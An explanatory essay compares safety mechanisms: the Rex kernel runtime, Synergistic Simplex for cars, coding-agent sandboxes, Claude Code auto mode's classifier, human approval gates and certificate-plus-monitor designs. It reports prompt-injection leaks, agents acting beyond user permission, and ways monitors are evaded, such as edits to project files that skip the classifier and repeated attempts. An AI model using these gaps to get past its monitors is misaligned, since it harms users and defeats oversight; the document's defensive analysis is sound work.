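Rex programs are written in a restricted, safe form of Rust, whose compiler rules out many memory errors before the program runs. During the run, other checks confirm that a position lies within a list and, where necessary, that enough stack memory is left. A timer stops any program that takes too long. If a check fails, Rex ends the program, releases the program's locks and other resources, and returns control to the kernel.

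The researchers used Rex to rewrite BMC, a program that speeds up a widely used data cache. BMC's developers had needed seven eBPF programs with 513 lines of code to satisfy the verifier, while the Rex version has 326 lines. On eight processor cores it handled 1.98 million requests per second, against 1.92 million for the original. Some operations became slower (taking and releasing a lock took 183 nanoseconds instead of 130), but this did not visibly affect BMC. The run-time checks therefore recovered the lost behavior with almost no loss of speed.

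However, a program that passes the verifier should run to its end, whereas a Rex program may stop halfway. Rex then removes it from the kernel, along with any other Rex programs that share its data, because that data may be inconsistent. The operator also has to trust the Rust compiler, which is larger than the verifier, and 360 lines of Rex's own code that the compiler can't fully check. Rex is meant to protect the kernel from programming mistakes, not from attackers.

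### Braking less often

A car's safety system usually stops an action by braking, and a car that brakes for no reason loses time or never arrives. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) reduced this loss by letting the verified part of a self-driving system use information from the learned part.

They started from Perception Simplex, an earlier Simplex design for cars in which a learned system drives and a simpler detector looks for obstacles in laser measurements. The detector is certain to find any obstacle above a minimum height, which increases with distance. If the detector finds an obstacle that the learned system has missed, the car brakes to a stop. But the detector has no information about lanes, so the car also brakes for obstacles it would have passed safely.

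Synergistic Simplex gives the safety layer the learned system's estimate of where the lanes are. The car then brakes for an obstacle in its own lane, only releases the accelerator for one in the next lane, and ignores obstacles farther away. The researchers simulated a parked obstacle that the learned system had missed, with ten runs for each design and position:

| Design | Obstacle in own lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle in next lane: routes completed | Average time for completed routes |
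|---|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | 10 | 10 | 10.5 s |
| Perception Simplex | 0 | 1 | 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 | 7 | 15.1 s |

No car hit the obstacle in the next lane. The lane information therefore recovered most of the routes that Perception Simplex had lost, although the cars still drove more slowly than with the learned system alone.

When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, both safety designs stopped the car, which ended the run. In a separate experiment with different driving software, the safety layer sent the obstacle's location to the planner so that it could search for a way around. The car completed 29 of 39 routes (74%). It succeeded when it began changing lanes before reaching the braking zone.

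Bansal and colleagues prove that the car remains safe if obstacle detection is the only part that fails. They argue that this is the same guarantee as before, because a car with a wrong lane estimate was already in danger. But they show that the new design is riskier than Perception Simplex if obstacle detection and lane estimation fail at once.

Suppose a wrong lane estimate causes an accident 10% of the time by itself and misleads the safety layer 40% of the time, and a missed obstacle causes an accident 50% of the time if nothing intervenes. If both errors happen together, the risk of an accident is 55% with no safety layer, 10% under Perception Simplex, and 28% under Synergistic Simplex (0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.4).

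How much this matters depends on how often both parts fail together. The proof treats them as independent because neither uses the other's output. But in the experiment, both outputs came from the same learned driving model, so an input that causes errors in the model could affect both. The proof also assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles don't move toward the car.

### Sandboxes for coding agents

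Coding agents run commands on a developer's computer, and no one could write a specification for everything they might usefully do there. Their makers therefore often use a sandbox, which limits what a program can reach. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes the one in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The agent can change files only in its working folder and can connect only to approved servers. Both limits are necessary because an agent with free network access could send out private files, and one that could change any file could escape the sandbox.

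Inside the sandbox, the agent no longer has to ask permission before each command. Anthropic found that this reduced permission requests by 84% in internal use. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, reports that sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than others, and that most of the remaining requests are for internet access. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* says the company considered a more detailed allowlist of commands but built a sandbox instead.

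These figures measure interruptions, not how many more tasks the agents completed or how much damage the sandboxes prevented. They also use different permission systems as baselines, so 84% and 40% are not comparable.

A sandbox can enforce its rules correctly and still leak data if those rules allow too much. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes such a leak from Claude Cowork, an agent for office work. Cowork has to connect to Anthropic's servers, so the sandbox allowed those connections, but it didn't limit what the agent could do there. An outside researcher put a file with hidden instructions and an attacker's access key into the user's folder. The agent followed the instructions and uploaded other files from that folder to the attacker's Anthropic account. Anthropic now accepts only requests that carry the session's own key.

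Isolation can also hinder monitoring. Cowork originally ran entirely inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer within the real one, which customers' security software couldn't inspect. Administrators can retrieve the logs later, but this doesn't replace watching the agent as it works.

Some actions can't serve their purpose if the AI system is contained. A coding agent can do most of its work in one folder, but a travel agent can't book a room without contacting the hotel. The operator also can't undo a payment to an outside bank the way it can undo a change in a database. For these actions, the operator needs a monitor or a person to check them.

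### Letting a monitor decide

Claude Code's auto mode combines several of these treatments, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains. Tools that can't change anything run immediately, and so do edits to project files, because the user can review and undo them. A classifier, itself an AI model, judges everything else, such as shell commands and web requests. If it blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for another way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, the user has to step in. Auto mode is a working hybrid design, although it uses an allowlist where a stricter system would use proofs.

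The classifier has two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans toward blocking. The second takes another, more careful look at whatever the first one flagged. Anthropic measured both on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data:

| Classifier | Ordinary actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
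|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage allows nearly all the useful actions that the first would have blocked, but the classifier then misses about two and a half times as many overeager actions. Because there were only 52 cases, the true miss rate for overeager actions could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had approved. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

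When an action is wrongly blocked, the agent usually needs just one more attempt, so few tasks should fail because of the 0.4%. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, but those who chose to turn it on may already have been more productive.

### Asking a person

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) measured how many tasks an agent recovers when a person can approve its actions. The study's gate records the agent's actions and blocks prohibited combinations, such as reading a confidential document and then sending a message outside the company. It also blocks actions that don't fit the declared task. A person must approve any action with a high score for irreversibility, reach and sensitivity, and each approval is valid once and only for that exact action.

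Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 949 pairs of an AgentDojo task and an attack, three times in each setting. In the strict setting, the gate refused every action that needed approval. In the interactive setting, a simulated person could approve an action if approval was the only thing missing.

| Tasks | Completed without gate | Strict | With simulated approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 96.2% | 81.5% | 86.7% |
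| Banking | 68.8% | 50.0% | 58.8% |
| Travel | 59.8% | 55.7% | 60.0% |
| Slack | 73.0% | 56.5% | 60.0% |

Overall, the agent lost 13.9 percentage points with the gate in the strict setting and 8.6 with approval, so the simulated person recovered 38% of the loss. Approval recovered all of the loss in travel but only about a fifth in Slack, because other rules, which the simulated person couldn't overrule, blocked most of the lost tasks there.

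Muruaga distinguishes protections that follow from a fixed policy, such as the ban on certain combinations, from those that depend on how well someone has set them up, such as approval and the match with the declared task. To test both, Muruaga inserted harmful actions into another model's runs, as if an attacker had taken it over. The gate stopped all the data theft, but 18 of 609 attacks succeeded. In 14 of them, the harmful action was of the same general type as the user's task, for instance when both changed a calendar. In the other four, the list of banned combinations had a gap.

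Even the proved part therefore depends on the list being complete. On another benchmark, InjecAgent, removing a single pair of actions from the list raised the success rate of data theft from 0% to 39.9%.

A simulated person never gets tired or bored, but real users can. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that real users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so Anthropic also recruited 1,053 paid testers and replaced one request in each tester's session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

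The testers also rejected fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to only about 5% after 50 or more requests. They weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so a careful engineer on a live system would probably do better. Anthropic, which sells auto mode, still recommends that users review high-stakes changes themselves.

Counting completed tasks doesn't show whether a reviewer is careful or approves everything. In a test like Muruaga's, both kinds of reviewer would let the agent finish its legitimate tasks, but the one who approves everything would also approve the attacks.

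### How certificates help a monitor

An invented example shows what certificates add to a monitor. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, 100 of them unsafe. A monitor catches 95% of the unsafe actions and wrongly blocks 2% of the safe ones. It therefore blocks 198 safe actions and lets 5 unsafe ones through.

Suppose the gate first accepts certificates for 80% of the safe actions. The monitor then screens only the other 1,980 safe actions and all 100 unsafe ones, because a sound checker never certifies an unsafe action. The table also includes a stricter monitor, which catches 99% of the unsafe actions but blocks 10% of the safe ones.

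| Design | Safe actions blocked | Unsafe actions let through |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates only | 1,980 | 0 |
| Monitor only | 198 | 5 |
| Stricter monitor only | 990 | 1 |
| Certificates, then monitor | about 40 | 5 |
| Certificates, then stricter monitor | 198 | 1 |

With the same monitor, certificates reduce the number of blocked safe actions from 198 to about 40, but the same 5 unsafe actions get through. Certificates reduce harm only if the operator also makes the monitor stricter. The operator can make it strict enough to block as many safe actions as without certificates, which lets through 1 unsafe action instead of 5, or choose a level of strictness in between.

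If the gate certifies a share c of the safe actions, the monitor can block 1/(1 − c) times as large a share of the remaining safe actions for the same total loss. With 80% certified, that share can be five times as large.

In auto mode, both stages together block 0.4% of ordinary actions, while the first stage alone blocks 8.5%. An operator who used only the stricter first stage would have to certify about 95% of the ordinary actions it blocks to bring the share blocked back down to 0.4%. In return, the share of overeager actions that the classifier misses would fall from 17% to 6.6%.

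This assumes that the monitor is equally likely to block any safe action, which is optimistic. The easiest actions to certify are probably routine ones that a monitor would have allowed anyway. In the worst case, all 198 safe actions that the monitor blocked in the example are among the 1,980 that have no certificate. Certification then recovers none of them, and a stricter monitor would block more safe actions.

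### Attackers choose the weakest check

The example also treats the unsafe actions as a random sample, but an attacker will look for the ones that the monitor misses. A certificate checker doesn't have this weakness if it is sound and its model is right, so attackers will concentrate on the uncertified actions.

Repeated attempts make an attacker more likely to succeed. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting past the monitor, an attacker who gets 20 attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. With the stricter monitor, which misses 1% of attempts, the chance is 18%. If the system stops the agent after three attempts, these chances fall to 14% and 3%. A limit on blocked actions, like the one in auto mode, is therefore an important part of the design.

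Anthropic had the AI safety company Apollo Research search for attacks that auto mode missed. Anthropic then improved the classifier, and Apollo tested it again, partly with attacks it had kept secret. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. In another evaluation, none of 720 attempts to hijack the agent with hostile text succeeded. But the attackers had developed those attacks against an older Claude model, and even without auto mode the attacks succeeded against the newer models only 0.09% of the time. The result is therefore little evidence of how well the monitor would stop an attacker who has studied it.

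Attackers can also use actions that skip the monitor. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarizes a stress test with 128 scenarios in which it was unclear what the user had permitted. Auto mode missed 81% of the unauthorized actions, many because the agent made the change by editing a project file, which the classifier never checks. The scenarios were deliberately ambiguous, so the figure doesn't apply to everyday use. But an operator who lets unproven actions skip the monitor should expect some to be unsafe.

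Some attacks show a monitor no sign that anything is wrong. In an exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a harmful request into Claude Code, and the agent sent out the employee's access keys in 24 of 25 attempts. The request seemed to be what the user wanted because it came from the user. A sandbox that kept the keys out of the agent's reach or blocked the outgoing connection would have prevented the leak, regardless of who made the request.

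### When two checks miss the same thing

An operator might add a second monitor to catch unsafe actions that the first one misses. If each monitor independently misses 5% of unsafe actions, 0.25% get past both. If both miss the same actions, 5% still get through.

In Anthropic's experiment with the testers, auto mode's classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. If the testers had caught these at the same rate as dangerous commands overall, they would have caught about 16, but they caught 6. This suggests that the commands the classifier missed were also harder for people to catch. Adding a person to auto mode would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

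Two AI models may have even more in common. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues warn in *GURU* (2026) that a learned model's confidence in its own answer has the same blind spots as the answer. They point to the nuclear industry, where the main worry about digital controls is a fault shared by every identical copy, and the usual defense is to combine different designs. Their company sells a system based on this principle, but the argument doesn't depend on its product.

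OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has less of this diversity because a separate Codex agent reviews its requests to leave the sandbox. OpenAI reports that sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often than under manual approval, and that the reviewer approves around 99% of requests. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that only the reviewer changes and the sandbox's limits stay the same. If the two agents have similar weaknesses, the reviewer may approve some of the first agent's mistakes.

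Anthropic reduces one source of shared errors by showing the classifier only the user's messages and the agent's actions, so the agent's explanations can't bias it and hostile text in a web page never reaches it. But the classifier also can't determine whether the agent found a job number in a database or made it up.

### Giving people fewer decisions

Tired reviewers can undo much of what a monitor achieves if they can overrule it. In the example with certificates, the stricter monitor blocks 198 safe and 99 unsafe actions. A perfect reviewer would release only the safe ones. Reviewers who, like the testers, reject only 13.6% of unsafe actions would release about 86 of the 99. Including the one the monitor missed, about 87 unsafe actions would run, compared with 5 under the original monitor alone.

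Real reviewers would probably do better than this, because a third of the requests they see would be unsafe and each would come with a warning. They would also judge only 297 requests instead of 10,000. Certificates and monitors can therefore make human review more useful by leaving people fewer decisions. To protect against the remaining mistakes, an operator can bar reviewers from releasing certain actions. Auto mode does this for data leaks, and users who want to run such a command have to leave auto mode or run it themselves.

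People also seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they are asked to approve but only 3% of requests for single actions. The 39% rate shows that users read plans before they answer, so it is better to ask for approval of a plan than of each command in a long series. The rate doesn't measure how well people notice danger, because many of the rejected plans were probably safe but not what the user wanted.
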